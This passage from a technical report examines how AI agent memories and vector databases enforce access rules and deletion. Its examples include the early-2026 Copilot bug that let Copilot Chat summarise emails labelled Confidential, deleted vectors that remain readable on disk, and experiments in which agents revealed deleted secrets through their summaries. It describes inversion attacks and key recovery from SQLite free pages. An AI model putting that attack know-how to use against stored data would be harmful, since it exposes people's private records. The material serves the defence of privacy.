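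Which software applies the filter also matters. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) simulated 1,000 searches in which application code had to add the filter and had the kinds of bugs typical of such code. Forbidden entries got through in 0.2% of searches, and in none when the database itself checked each row. The 0.2% depends on the bugs the simulation included, but the database has a real advantage because it applies the rule to every search without relying on application code to add it.

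### Microsoft's semantic index

Microsoft's organisation-wide index for Copilot covers everyone's SharePoint files and limits each person's results to files that person can already open. Microsoft says Copilot uses the same access controls as its other services, and indexing a file doesn't change who may open it. New files on SharePoint sites that at least two people can open enter the index daily, and edits to indexed files enter it immediately. These timings apply to the files' content, not their permissions.

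Sharing a file through a company-wide link adds its information only to the personal indexes of people who open the link, so the file doesn't appear in everyone's results. Administrators can't turn the semantic index off, but they can exclude a whole site, an option that Microsoft reserves for sensitive material such as payroll. This also removes the site from ordinary search, so Alice and Hana could no longer search for D.

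The access rule enforces whatever permissions the company has set, including mistaken ones. If somebody once opened the payroll folder to all staff, Omar could already read D before it was indexed, but he would have had to find it. With the search index, a general question about pay could return it.

### The Copilot incident of early 2026

In January 2026, some organisations found that Copilot Chat was summarising emails they had labelled Confidential, even though they had set a data loss prevention (DLP) policy to exclude anything with that label from Copilot. According to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), customers first reported the fault on 21 January. Microsoft issued advisory CW1226324 on 3 February and blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders.

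Other folders appear to have been unaffected. If Alice had emailed D to Hana under a Confidential label, the policy would have covered the copy in Hana's inbox but not the one in Alice's Sent Items. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* adds that sent messages presumably included whole threads, and so text from incoming emails. TechInformed found that the public copies of Microsoft's incident report did not give the date of the coding error or the number of organisations affected or emails processed.

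The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* reports, based on Microsoft's alerts to customers, that the company found the cause and began deploying a fix within three hours of logging the fault. Distributing the fix took much longer. By 20 February, it had reached most affected systems, and Microsoft later told The Stack that it had deployed a configuration update to enterprise customers worldwide.

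Microsoft said that nobody saw anything they weren't already authorised to see. The user had written the affected emails, which were in the user's own folders. Microsoft also said that its access controls and data protection policies "remained intact", but conceded that Copilot had not behaved as intended.

The first claim is plausible, since Copilot was summarising people's own messages for them. If so, the incident broke a restriction on how the text could be used, not on who could read it. Alice may read her own email about D, but the company had decided that the email's text should not go into Copilot. The second claim is true only of the policy's settings, because for weeks the policy had no effect on two of the most ordinary folders in a mailbox.

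### One label, many paths

The emails kept their Confidential label throughout, so the failure lay in the software that was supposed to act on it. The same kind of policy also had gaps by design:

- When Microsoft (2025) extended it to email, it covered only messages sent on or after 1 January 2025.
- Until a rollout that Microsoft scheduled for April and May 2026, it covered files in SharePoint and OneDrive but not on a laptop. The software looked up a file's label by its web address, which a local file doesn't have. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) explains that the Office program now passes on the label directly.
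- A sensitive item without a label has nothing for a label rule to match. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) reports a planned control for such items in Copilot's Cowork feature, expected in January 2027.

CX Today's *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* quotes a warning in Microsoft's documentation that content excluded from Copilot in some Office programs could remain available to it in Teams and Copilot Chat.

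Liu's guarantee holds only if every path from memory to the model goes through the same check, including direct lookups and totals computed over many entries. If a call to the model fails, the software has to check again before retrying, because somebody may have lost access in between.

An organisation can test each path with a harmless decoy. After the fix was in place, Office365ITPros sent a Confidential email about an invented "Project Bunny" and then asked Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it had found an email but could not disclose the contents. That reply confirmed that the email existed, which would be a leak if the project were secret and the person asking had not written the message. Placing a decoy in every folder and repeating the test after each software update would probably have exposed the January fault quickly.

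### What a query filter doesn't cover

A query filter protects entries only from people who use the search, and there are several ways to bypass it. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, requires AI systems to filter embeddings by the user's permissions before the model receives any text. *Preserving Source Data Access Controls in AI Systems*, from FINOS, lists a lack of access control, encryption and audit logs on the vector store itself as a separate threat.

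| Path | Why the filter does not apply | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|
| Raw index files | Someone with access to the server can copy them and read them with other software | Encryption and few server accounts |
| Backups | They hold the vectors outside the running search system | Encryption, and a permissions update before a restored index goes live |
| Administrator exports | The account may bypass the filter, and the exported file may omit the lists of readers | Approval and logging of each export |
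| Memory entries without permissions | The filter has no list to check | Refusing to store an entry whose sources are unknown |

Restoring a backup can also undo a correct permission change. If the company restores last week's index on the Monday after Hana's removal takes effect, her name returns to D's chunks until the indexing program runs again.

Memory entries are the path most specific to agents. In Microsoft's design, an entry with a blank list of readers matches nobody, so a summary the agent saved without permissions would be hidden even from Alice. This is safe but inconvenient, and a developer might respond by treating blank lists as public. The Engram memory system exposed its users' facts this way. More often, the agent's memory is in a different store from the company's documents, and the indexing program never touches it. Searching the filtered index for Omar's question then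 returns nothing from D, but the agent also searches its memory, where s has no list of readers.

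## What stays on disk after a vector is deleted

The company must delete memo D by 30 June, and under the inheritance rule it must delete the memo's vectors too. A vector database can confirm a deletion while the vector is still in its files, where a stolen disk or an old backup would expose it. People use "deletion" for three outcomes, which look identical to someone who only runs searches.

| Outcome | What a search returns | What a copy of the disk contains |
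|---|---|---|
| *Soft deletion*: the database marks the record as deleted | Nothing | The vector, intact |
| *Erasure*: the database removes or overwrites the data | Nothing | At most, remnants in old disk blocks |
| *Cryptographic erasure*: the data stay encrypted and the operator destroys the key | Nothing | Numbers that nobody can decrypt |

In *Ghost Echoes*, Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026) deleted records from five vector search systems in 270 trials, and no later search returned a deleted record. This confirms that the systems hide deleted records from searches, but it provides no evidence about what remains in their files.

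### Why a graph index keeps deleted vectors

Large vector indexes most commonly use an HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world) graph. It links each vector to a limited number of near neighbours, often 16 or 32, and arranges the vectors in layers. The bottom layer holds all the vectors, and the top layers hold few so that a search can cross the collection quickly. A search starts at the top, moves repeatedly to the neighbour closest to the query, and drops to the next layer when it can get no closer.

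Searches therefore pass through vectors that they do not return. If v connects the payroll entries to the budget entries, removing v could cut off a route to budget sheet B.

Repairing the gap is slow because each vector stores its outgoing links but not its incoming ones. To remove a vector cleanly, the software has to find every vector that links to it. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2026) explain in *MERIT* that storing links in both directions would double the link data, and that the alternative is to scan the graph or run extra searches. In one of their tests, three existing methods took between 2 and 14 times as long to delete a vector as to insert one. Their own method, also called MERIT, repairs only the links that a short search can find and invalidates the rest, so a deletion takes about as long as an insertion. MERIT is designed for fast and accurate search, so an operator with a legal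 deadline would still need to check that the software overwrites the old vector.

In *How Should We Evaluate Data Deletion in Graph-Based ANN Indexes?*, Yamashita, Amagata and Matsui (2025) compared three ways of deleting vectors from an HNSW graph. Marking vectors as deleted was the fastest, but search accuracy kept falling over repeated rounds of deletion and insertion. Removing vectors without repairing the links lowered accuracy, which then stabilized. Rebuilding the graph from the remaining vectors preserved accuracy but required a lot of computation. When high accuracy is required, they suggest marking vectors until accuracy is about to fall below a target, and then rebuilding the graph.

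Other designs also delay removing deleted vectors. *FreshDiskANN* (2021) describes an index that keeps using deleted vectors to guide searches and removes them in a batch once they make up 1% to 10% of the index. In *Enhancing HNSW Index for Real-Time Updates* (2024), a deleted vector stays in the graph until a new one replaces it. All these schedules depend on accuracy or on the number of changes, so none guarantees that D's vectors will be removed by a particular date.

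### Reading deleted vectors from the files

In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) tested whether someone with the raw files could read deleted vectors. They embedded 5,000 Wikipedia articles, each cut to 512 characters, loaded the vectors into three systems and tried to delete 500 from each.

The evidence is clearest for ChromaDB, an open-source vector database. An ordinary lookup of a deleted record returned nothing, but the folder on disk was as large as before. The researchers opened the index file with hnswlib, the library ChromaDB uses for its graph, and read back all 500 vectors. Each was practically identical to the original, with a cosine similarity above 0.999.

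The result for FAISS, a software library for vector search, differs because no deletion took place. The index type the researchers chose has no delete function, and its removal command produces an error. They read back all 5,000 vectors, including the 500 they had designated as deleted. An application built on this index has to hide deleted records itself and rebuild the index to remove them.

The researchers could not read the storage format of Weaviate, another vector database, and extracted no vectors from it. They saw only that its files grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after the deletion. This could happen if the vectors were still there, but the files would also grow at first in a database that logs a deletion and removes the data later. The paper nevertheless lists Weaviate among the systems in which deleted vectors persist.

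Vectors marked as deleted can also slow live searches. In a FAISS test, searches took 34.8 microseconds with 50 marked vectors in the graph and 33.3 without them. Chakraborttii and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use this difference to tell soft deletion from real removal, though 1.5 microseconds would be hard to detect over a network.

Mukkuzhi and colleagues argue that a deleted record also leaves a trace in search results. The average position of the top five vectors shifted by 0.152 after they deleted the top result for a query, but by only 0.041 after they deleted a similar record from outside the top five. Deleting a top result always changes the top five, because another record moves up. Rebuilding the index without the record produced the same shift of 0.152, so the cause is probably the record's absence rather than leftover links. Someone who compares results from before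 and after can tell that something was deleted, as they could after any real deletion.

### Why facts leak when little of the wording does

Chakraborttii and colleagues then ran the vec2text inversion attack on deleted vectors, at first without training it on similar texts. They measured the overlap in wording with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has L words and the two texts have m and n words, the usual score is

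2L / (m + n)

| Texts | ROUGE-L | Facts recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 98 Wikipedia biographies of living people | 0.185 | 25.5% of names, 46.4% of places, 6.2% of organisations |
| 1,000 invented patient records | 0.085 | 65.0% of first names, 49.9% of surnames, 28.0% of diagnoses, no dates of birth |
| 1,000 simulated health records in a standard format | 0.290 | All ages and genders |
| 100 real intensive-care notes | 0.005 to 0.009 | Not reported |

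A reconstruction that scores near 0.2 can still reveal a secret, because ROUGE-L, like BLEU and token F1, gives names and figures no extra weight. Suppose the memo reads "Following the March review, the board agreed that Bob's salary will rise to 74,000, with payment starting in February next year." An attacker reconstructs "Staff records show Bob's pay is now 74,000 after a decision by company directors this winter." The texts have 21 and 16 words and share only "Bob's" and "74,000", so the score is 4/37, or 0.11, although the attacker has learned Bob's new salary.

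A low score can equally mean that nothing leaked. When the researchers added enough noise to Wikipedia vectors to remove any resemblance to the originals, the reconstructions still scored about 0.073, because any two fluent English texts share some common words. Reconstructions of the invented patient records scored barely higher, yet the attack recovered half the surnames.

Two checks support the recovered names. Inverting 200 random vectors produced no correct patient surname. The researchers also picked 50 deleted records whose names and other details appeared nowhere in the remaining data, and recovered such details from nine. The figures for gender are weaker evidence because a guess would be right about half the time.

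The attack failed on the real intensive-care notes, which are full of doctors' shorthand. Further training on 43,324 medical samples and some of the notes raised ROUGE-L to 0.077, about the score pure noise gave on Wikipedia text. Generating the text differently raised it to 0.232, but only for the records the researchers retained at that stage, and they did not report how many names or diagnoses this recovered. It is therefore unknown whether patients' details can be recovered from deleted vectors of real clinical notes.

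A single pass of the attack took 31 milliseconds per record, so one graphics processor could invert a million deleted vectors in under nine hours. That pass gave 98% of the final quality, so vec2text's rounds of correction, which are so important for short texts, added almost nothing here. This may be why rounding each number to 8 bits lowered ROUGE-L only from 0.207 to 0.193, although the same rounding had sharply reduced recovery in the tests by Seputis and colleagues.

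The results suggest that names in the salary memo are at greater risk than figures. The attack recovered no dates of birth or medical record numbers, and the vector v represents a much longer text than those in the study. Someone who found v on a disk in July would be more likely to learn that the memo mentions Bob than what he will earn, and v is still less of a danger than the vector of the fact f.

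### Encrypting the vectors and destroying the key

Chakraborttii and colleagues propose a remedy they call *epoch key rotation*. Each user has a separate encryption key for each period. When a user asks for deletion, the software encrypts that user's vectors with the current key, destroys the key and starts a new period with a new one. The encrypted vectors stay in the graph, and the software signs a record of the event for auditors.

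Encrypting 500 vectors took 2.5 milliseconds and encrypting 5,000 took 25 milliseconds, while a full rebuild took 2.25 seconds. Inversion recovered nothing from the encrypted vectors. Search gets less accurate, however, because each encrypted vector is a random point that still occupies a place in the graph. The share of correct results among the top ten fell to 90.4%, so the operator still has to clear out the encrypted vectors from time to time.

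The method's weak point is the key, which may survive deletion. Chakraborttii and colleagues found that if the software stores keys in SQLite, a database engine that keeps its data in a single file, a deleted key remains readable in the file's free pages. According to SQLite's *Documentation Source Text* (2016), the database doesn't normally overwrite deleted content because doing so slows it down. An operator can turn on `secure_delete`, which overwrites deleted content with zeros, before deleting a key, or run `VACUUM` afterwards. Even then, O'Reilly's *SQLITE_SECURE_DELETE* warns that the file system may write the zeros to a new block and leave the old one on the device. Chakraborttii and colleagues therefore recommend keeping keys in separate, dedicated hardware.

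The same default can expose the text stored beside a vector. *Secure delete in SQLite* gives an example in which the word "helloworld" is still in the database file after it is deleted. If an agent's memory keeps the text of D's chunks in such a file, an intruder can read Bob's salary there after the chunks are deleted, without inverting a vector.

Timing also limits the method. The version the researchers measured encrypts vectors only when somebody asks for deletion, so until then the vectors are readable on disk and in every backup. The researchers acknowledge that copies made before encryption stay readable. Overwriting each vector with random numbers would give the same protection and leave no key to lose. The researchers score a full rebuild as leaving everything recoverable because of earlier copies, but those copies are just as much a problem for their own method.

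A key is more useful if the software encrypts vectors before first writing them to disk and decrypts them only in memory. Destroying the key then makes the backups unreadable too. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), the US government's guidance on clearing storage devices, covers this method, called cryptographic erasure. According to a summary by BitRaser, a vendor of erasure software, the method is valid only if all the sensitive data on the device was encrypted, and it may be unsuitable if anyone backed up the keys.

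The signed record shows when the operator declared the key destroyed, but it can't show that no copy survives. A key for each user is also too broad for deleting one memo, because destroying Alice's key would make her other vectors from that period unreadable too. A narrower key would have to cover D and everything made from it, and identifying those items depends on lineage.

### How long a deleted vector can survive

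Three vendors describe what happens after a deletion in their current documentation: Qdrant's *Optimizer*, Weaviate's *Vector index* and the data deletion page from Pinecone.

| Database | When it removes marked data | Longest survival stated |
|---|---|---|
| Qdrant | When it next rebuilds that part of the index | None |
| Weaviate | In cleanup runs, by default every 300 seconds | None |
| Pinecone | In background cleanup | 90 days |

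Qdrant divides its index into segments. With the values in its sample configuration, it rebuilds a segment to remove deleted entries once the segment holds at least 1,000 entries and more than 20% of them are marked as deleted. Deleting a few vectors from a large segment would not trigger a rebuild, nor would deletions from a small agent memory with its own segment, such as the 967 derived entries in the experiment by Ameur and colleagues. Rebuilds for other reasons also remove marked entries, but if none occurs, a deleted vector can stay on disk indefinitely. An operator with a deadline can lower both thresholds, or make Qdrant rebuild its older segments by changing an index setting.

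Weaviate cleans deleted vectors out of its graph every 300 seconds by default, but disk space can take longer to come back. In *Volume and objects size going up instead of down*, the user afstkla reported that disk use was unchanged more than 48 hours after deleting over half of a database's objects. The report does not establish that anyone could still have read the vectors. Operators can also set a minimum number of deletions per cleanup run, and Weaviate suggests starting with a minimum of one million for a shard (one partition of the database) with 300 million objects. A few deleted vectors might then remain in the graph for a long time before there are enough deletions for a cleanup to run.

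Pinecone is the only one of the three to give a time limit. It marks data as deleted, blocks all access to it and removes it permanently within 90 days. If the company deleted v on 30 June, v could remain on disk until 28 September. To be certain v was gone by 30 June, the company would have to delete it by 1 April.

The vector may well disappear sooner. In an engineering post, Pinecone says its system never modifies files but writes new ones. It checks each shard for outdated files every four hours and runs a wider check every week. A monthly scan finds files that crashed processes left behind. If a customer deletes a whole index, Pinecone keeps it recoverable for 30 days in case the deletion was a mistake.

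Backups can outlast all these limits. Pinecone describes a backup as a static copy of an index, so deleting v from the live index does not remove it from a backup made on 29 June. The vector stays there until someone deletes the backup, and the deleted backup can take up to another 90 days to disappear. If the company creates a new index from that backup in August, v becomes searchable again. The company therefore needs to keep a list of deleted entries outside the backups, so that it can delete them again before anyone uses the restored index.

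## Deleting everything written from a document

Suppose the company has erased memo D and the vector v from every disk and backup by 30 June. On 1 July, the agent can still tell Alice what Bob will earn, because the summary s and the fact f are ordinary text in its memory. To meet the deadline under the inheritance rule, the company also has to delete these entries and everything the agent wrote using them.

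### The memo's lineage closure

The set to delete is D's lineage closure, meaning the memo and everything derived from it. Ameur and colleagues define it using an item's ancestors, which are its parents, their parents and so on. If Φ is the set of items to delete and Anc(o) is the set of ancestors of an item o, then

Cl(Φ) = Φ ∪ {o : Anc(o) ∩ Φ ≠ ∅}

The closure contains every item in Φ and every item with an ancestor in Φ. Software can compute it by following the recorded links from parent to child until it reaches items with no children. The links lead from D to v, s and f, and from s to n.

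Other starting points give smaller closures. The table leaves out the vectors of s, f and n.

| Item to delete | Its closure |
|---|---|
| Memo D | D, v, s, f, n |
| Budget sheet B | B, n |
| Summary s | s, n |
| Fact f | f |

Deleting D's closure leaves B in place, because B is an ancestor of n but not a descendant of D. But the deletion removes n, including the budget information in it that the company may keep until December.

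The closure keeps growing for as long as the agent uses s. Any entry the model writes with s in its prompt joins the closure, and so does any entry it later writes from that one. *PLACEMEM* (2026), a design for managing agent memory, also covers the saved numbers a model computed while reading, which a list of memories would omit. The servers that run a model can save these numbers to avoid processing the same text twice, and any saved for D belong in D's closure too.

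### Two aims of deletion

One possible aim of deletion is to prevent anyone from learning the memo's contents afterwards, even from a stolen disk. Another is to make the agent act as if it had never seen the memo. A system can achieve either aim without the other.

If the software marks s, f and n as unavailable, the agent stops using them, but a thief can still read them on the disk. The company might instead erase all three but overlook the instruction "Answer Bob's messages first", which the agent wrote after reading the memo. Nobody can learn a salary from this instruction, but the agent would not have written it without D.

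Making the agent behave as if D had never existed also requires restoring some information. Without the memo, the agent might have written a planning note from B alone, so erasing n may leave it with less information than if it had never read the memo. The most direct way to get this behavior is to rerun the agent's whole history without D. Ameur and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of computation and leaves the old data in storage.

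A legal deadline for deleting a document mainly concerns secrecy. The document's effect on the agent's behaviour matters more when someone withdraws it because it was wrong or because they don't want it to influence decisions.

### Testing an agent against one that never knew

An agent that gives the right answer after a deletion might have guessed it or learned it elsewhere. Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, ruled this out by testing agents in pairs:

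1. One agent received a message containing an invented secret code, and its twin received a neutral message. Everything else was the same.
2. Software joined each agent's messages into a summary.
3. It deleted the message with the code, or the neutral one, but left the summary in place.
4. The researchers asked each agent for the code and counted only exact answers.

With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, one question recovered the code in 68% of 200 pairs, and in 64% of another 200 pairs that used unfamiliar names and wording. The twins never produced a code. Neither did agents that stored only separate messages and no summary, so the summary was the source of the leak.

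The model could, unsurprisingly, read the code in the summary, which repeated the messages word for word. Real summaries leave things out. But in the first set, the model also failed on all 50 pairs in which the code was split across messages, which might suggest that splitting a secret protects it.

In a second experiment, however, three models rebuilt codes that no single record contained in full. Each code consisted of a region, a word and a number. The researchers stored the three labelled parts in separate records and supplied the rule for joining them. The models rebuilt the code exactly in 62% to 99% of cases. When the researchers left out the number, no model recovered the whole code, but between 69 and 104 of every 104 agents still revealed the region or the word.

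Saleh and colleagues then used software that removed every summary whose recorded sources included the deleted message, and rebuilt each one from the remaining messages. Recovery fell to zero in every test. However, the software had a complete record of sources, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work in a product whose record is incomplete.

The researchers also tried a filter that prevents the agent from storing the exact code again, but it didn't reduce the number of codes the agent revealed, because the summary was still there. Storing the code again can still make the agent more likely to reveal it later. In one set of 76 cases where Qwen had revealed a code, it produced the code again in a new session 64 times if the software had not saved the answer and all 76 times if it had. Saving the answer had no consistent effect on the other two models.

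Anyone who audits a deletion should also read the agent's full replies. In one test, the scoring software could not read the format specified in the prompt, so two models scored zero even though about three quarters of their replies contained the code.

### Deleting messages by what the model saw

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) applies the closure to ordinary conversations. Deleting a message also deletes every reply that the model wrote with that message, or a reply derived from it, in its context.

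A short context is not enough to keep earlier information out of later messages. For example, a user says in their first message that they live in Paris, and the model sees only the five most recent messages. By the eighth message, the first is out of view. But the fourth message drew on the first, and the eighth draws on the fourth, so the eighth still reveals where the user lives.

Most chatbots always show the model the latest exchange, so each reply depends on the one before it, and deleting one message means deleting everything that follows. Ohrimenko's DeLLM system instead retrieves up to five earlier messages similar to the user's question and records them as the reply's parents.

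To test it, Ohrimenko used 100 invented people, with ten facts about each. The user shared the facts, asked the system to delete one, and then asked about that fact and three others. The table gives the results for OpenAI's gpt-4.1-nano.

| System | Correct answers about the deleted fact | Correct answers about other facts |
|---|---|---|
| Model that sees the whole conversation and receives a request to forget | 96% | 99.7% |
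| DeLLM | 2.5% | 100% |
| Model with no memory | 1% | Not reported |

Asking a model to forget something therefore has almost no effect while the text remains in its context.

Searching for similar messages and deleting the matches also worked badly. In a test on 20 of the invented people, a broad search cut correct answers about the deleted facts to 9%, but also cut those about the other facts from 100% to 86%. Matching DeLLM's deletion rate required a search so broad that correct answers about the other facts fell to 25.8%. A company that searches its agent's memory for "salary" and deletes the results would face the same trade-off.

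DeLLM concerns the model's behaviour, since Ohrimenko's definition allows a system to hide messages from the model without erasing them. The graph also omits links between the user's own messages, so if the user separately mentions running beside the Seine, that message remains after "I live in Paris" is deleted. Similarly, the note from Bob's own message remains after D is deleted.

### Keys that follow the lineage

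Destroying an encryption key can make even old backups unreadable. But if each item has its own key, an entry s derived from document D stays readable after the company destroys D's key. It also stays readable if all items from the same period share a key, because the software re-encrypts everything from that period except D under a new key. In Linera, a system Ameur and colleagues designed for secrecy, each entry's key depends on its parents' keys, so destroying D's key makes everything derived from D unreadable.

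The system holds one master secret, S. A function F combines S with an item's random tag t to produce a number for that item. In the running example, three of the keys are

k_D = F(S, t_D)

k_s = H(k_D, F(S, t_s))

k_n = H(k_s, k_B, F(S, t_n))

H is a one-way function that mixes its inputs into a new key. Storage and deletion then work as follows:

1. When the agent receives D, the software computes k_D and encrypts the memo with it.
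2. When the agent writes s, the software computes k_s from k_D and encrypts the summary. It does the same for f, and later computes k_n from the keys of s and B.
3. To read an entry, the software recomputes the key from S and the recorded list of parents.
4. To delete D, it replaces S with a new secret that gives the same result for every tag except t_D, for which it gives none.
5. Nobody can now compute k_D, so nobody can compute k_s or the key of f, and without k_s nobody can compute k_n. B's key doesn't depend on D, so B stays readable.

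The software doesn't have to find every copy of s, because a copy in last year's backup can only be read with the same key. Restoring that backup in August would bring back only encrypted data. The company can also delete s and n and keep D, because k_s depends on s's own tag as well as on D's key.

Step 4 works because S is the top of a binary tree of secret numbers. Hashing a number two different ways gives the two numbers below it, and each tag describes a path down to one number in the bottom row. With three-digit tags, the bottom row has eight numbers. To delete tag 101, the software replaces the top number with those at 0, 11 and 100. From these it can compute the other seven numbers in the bottom row, but it can't compute 101, because that would require the number at 10 and nobody can reverse the hash to get that from 100. Linera uses tags of 32 binary digits, so each deletion adds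 at most 32 numbers to the stored secret, or a little over a kilobyte.

Linera encrypts vectors in groups, with a key computed from the keys of all the group's members. When the company deletes D, the software decrypts each group that contains an affected vector, destroys D's key, and re-encrypts the remaining vectors as a new group. Every copy of the old group then becomes unreadable.

The guarantee depends on destroying the old master secret, because anyone who kept a copy could still compute every key, including D's. Ameur and colleagues suggest keeping the secret in dedicated security hardware. Linera also leaves the links between items unencrypted, so an attacker can learn, for example, that a deleted item had three children, though not what any of them contained.

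### What an attacker could still recover

Ameur and colleagues tested Linera by planting secrets, such as an apartment's door code and the building manager's name, in long conversations. A model wrote memories from the conversations, and the researchers then deleted the messages containing the secrets. Their simulated attacker obtained every file and all the current keys. A secret counted as recovered if the attacker found its exact value, used a stored vector to pick it out from 99 decoys, or found its topic in a memory written from the deleted message.

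The small run used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 35 secrets, and the large run used a 7-billion-parameter model and 71 secrets.

| Deletion method | Recovered in the small run (of 35) | Recovered in the large run (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 35 | 70 |
| One key per object, or one per period | 22 | 67 |
| Linera, with parents chosen by similarity | 3 | 13 |
| Linera, with everything in the prompt as a parent | 0 | 0 |

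Ordinary deletion failed partly because the deleted messages were still in unused parts of the database file. Encrypting each object separately solved that problem but left the copies in the model's memories readable. The larger model copied the exact secret into at least one memory for 60 of the 71 secrets, while the smaller one did so for 14 of 35. A more capable model may make ordinary deletion less effective, but two models are too few to show a trend. Both are also much smaller than the leading models.

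Under the attributed rule, which chooses parents by similarity, Linera leaked only the topics of secrets in the small run, never an exact value.

Ameur and colleagues also tested the Mem0 memory system with 60 messages. As a user might, they searched for memories about each secret topic and deleted all 20 matches. Six secrets were still on disk, in a history file where Mem0 records the text of memories it deletes. When they added Linera, the attacker found no secrets.

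### How much else disappears

Linera's guarantee can cause the loss of many entries, because deleting a source also erases those that merely had it in their history. In the Mem0 test, only 3 of 130 memories remained. In the small run, Linera erased 526 items to delete 35 messages when it counted everything in the prompt as a parent, compared with 56 when it chose parents by similarity.

How much a deletion erases depends mainly on how many sources each entry was derived from. In the large run, the researchers compared a model that summarised whole sessions and also read earlier memories with one that took facts from four conversation turns (individual messages) at a time and read no earlier memories. The average entry was derived from 181.5 turns with the first model and 3.8 with the second. Deleting a random 1% of turns erased 73.0% of the first model's derived memories and 3.8% of the second's,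 close to what the fan-in formula predicts.

The loss can also grow over time if the agent keeps writing from its own memories. In a simulated store of 100,000 items where new entries drew on earlier ones, deleting one message erased a median of 13,023 other items. When every entry came directly from original messages, the median was 9. If the agent reads s whenever it summarises a session about pay, and later writes from those summaries, deleting D on 30 June could remove much of what it wrote after s.

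Short windows don't suit every kind of memory, because a model given only four turns and no earlier entries can't write a note like n, which combines a memo with a budget from a different session. Such a model also copies secrets more often, 68 of 71 in the large run, so short windows protect secrets only if the copies are deleted too.

### Rewriting from what survives

After a deletion, the model can replace entries that disappeared only because they shared a source with the deleted material. It writes the replacements from the remaining messages and memories of each affected session, which the software gives it. These replacements don't weaken the guarantee because D is not among their ancestors.

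For example, the agent could replace n with a note written from B alone. The replacement would inherit only B's restrictions, so Omar could read it and the company could keep it until December. Any salary information in n would rightly be gone.

Rewriting almost completely restored answer quality in the large run. The table gives the token F1 of the model's answers against the correct ones, counting only questions whose supporting messages had survived.

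| Stage | Whole sessions | Four-turn windows |
|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 27.8 | 31.8 |
| After deleting 1% of turns | 13.8 | 30.7 |
| After rewriting | 27.9 | 31.8 |
| After deleting 10% of turns | 2.0 | 26.6 |
| After rewriting | 27.3 | 31.9 |

After the 1% deletion, the model had to summarise 169 sessions again, which took 19 minutes on one graphics processor. With four-turn windows, it had to rewrite only 57 short passages. In this test, the short windows also produced better answers before any deletion.

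A system can rewrite memories only if it still has the original material, so an agent that discards conversations after summarising them cannot. Operators therefore have to choose between keeping more original text, with all its restrictions, and losing more memories with each deletion.

The rewritten entry can also be wrong, especially if it contains a calculation. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested memories that depend on a person's own definitions, such as "important contacts" for people they have met at least a certain number of times in recent weeks. It measured separately whether the memory detected a change and whether its new value was correct.

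Detecting a change helped little when the model could not do the calculation. After a change of definition, a memory system that never detected the change was correct on 7.5% of the affected items, while one that detected nearly every change and had the model recalculate the value was correct on 6.7%. Across four open models with 8 to 20 billion parameters, the model correctly recalculated at most 25% of such values, while fixed code got at least 91% right. Programs that the model wrote itself made up most of that difference in accuracy, and a Claude model that saw all the relevant records was nearly as accurate as the fixed code.

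If the company deletes one employee's file, code should therefore recalculate the total cost of pay rises, and the model can rewrite the sentences around that figure. Xu and colleagues also tested deletions where the correct response was that the information was no longer available. A replacement entry should likewise leave out missing information, because a guess would look like something the agent had read.

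### Blocking an entry when the agent next uses it

Some systems keep derived entries in storage but stop the agent from using them. ClawMMU does this by comparing the revocation counters in an entry's label with the current ones. *PACMI* (2026) describes a memory that marks entries as invalid and passes the mark along the links from source to derived entry. Its search leaves out marked entries. Entries that depend less directly on the changed information stay available but rank lower until the agent can verify them.

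In *PACMI*'s example, a hotel turns out to have no rooms on the planned date. Plans based on that hotel should stop influencing the agent, but nobody needs to erase them for secrecy. *PLACEMEM* similarly blocks the reuse of an entry when its sources or period of validity are in doubt. It also extends corrections and deletions to summaries, indexes and saved computations.

Blocking takes effect at once and is easy to reverse, which helps if Alice revokes the wrong document, but it doesn't meet a deletion deadline. A system could block D's closure as soon as someone requests deletion, then erase it once an authorised person confirms the request. Confirmation is useful because deleting one source can erase thousands of entries. Ohrimenko suggests showing the user every message the system would remove and explaining why.

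### What four assistants do when a user deletes a chat

Commercial assistants mostly treat a conversation and the memories made from it as separate items. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, and the help pages of Google and Microsoft give these rules for what happens when a user deletes a chat.

| Assistant | What disappears besides the chat | What can remain |
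|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | No saved memories | Saved memories made from the chat, and files saved separately |
| Claude, current memory | No memory entries | Every memory entry made from the chat |
| Claude, older memory on Enterprise plans | The chat's summary and its part of the combined memory | Nothing in the combined memory, once it updates |
| Gemini | The activity record and documents created in the chat | Public links to the chat |
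| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Inferred details, within seven days, once the user has deleted every chat containing them | Saved memories |

When software regularly rebuilds its memory from existing chats, information from deleted chats is removed automatically. Claude's older system combined a user's conversations into one text and updated it every 24 hours, so a deleted chat soon stopped contributing. The current system saves separate entries by topic during the conversation, which makes new information available immediately, but Anthropic says the entries remain after the chat expires or the user deletes it. Users can delete entries one at a time or reset the whole memory.

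To remove D from ChatGPT after uploading the memo, Alice would have to delete the chat, any saved memory, any mention in the memory summary and any other chat that repeats the salaries. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* says that a file saved in the user's library must be deleted separately. If the memo were in a connected app, she would also have to remove it there or disconnect the app. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. The option "Don't mention this again" reduces references to the information but doesn't delete its source.

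Deleting a Gemini chat also deletes the documents and apps that the user created in it, according to Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps*. Information that the user asked Gemini to remember is stored separately, and in *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, Google tells users to delete it there item by item. Google's instructions for deleting chat activity don't mention this saved information, so users should check it separately.

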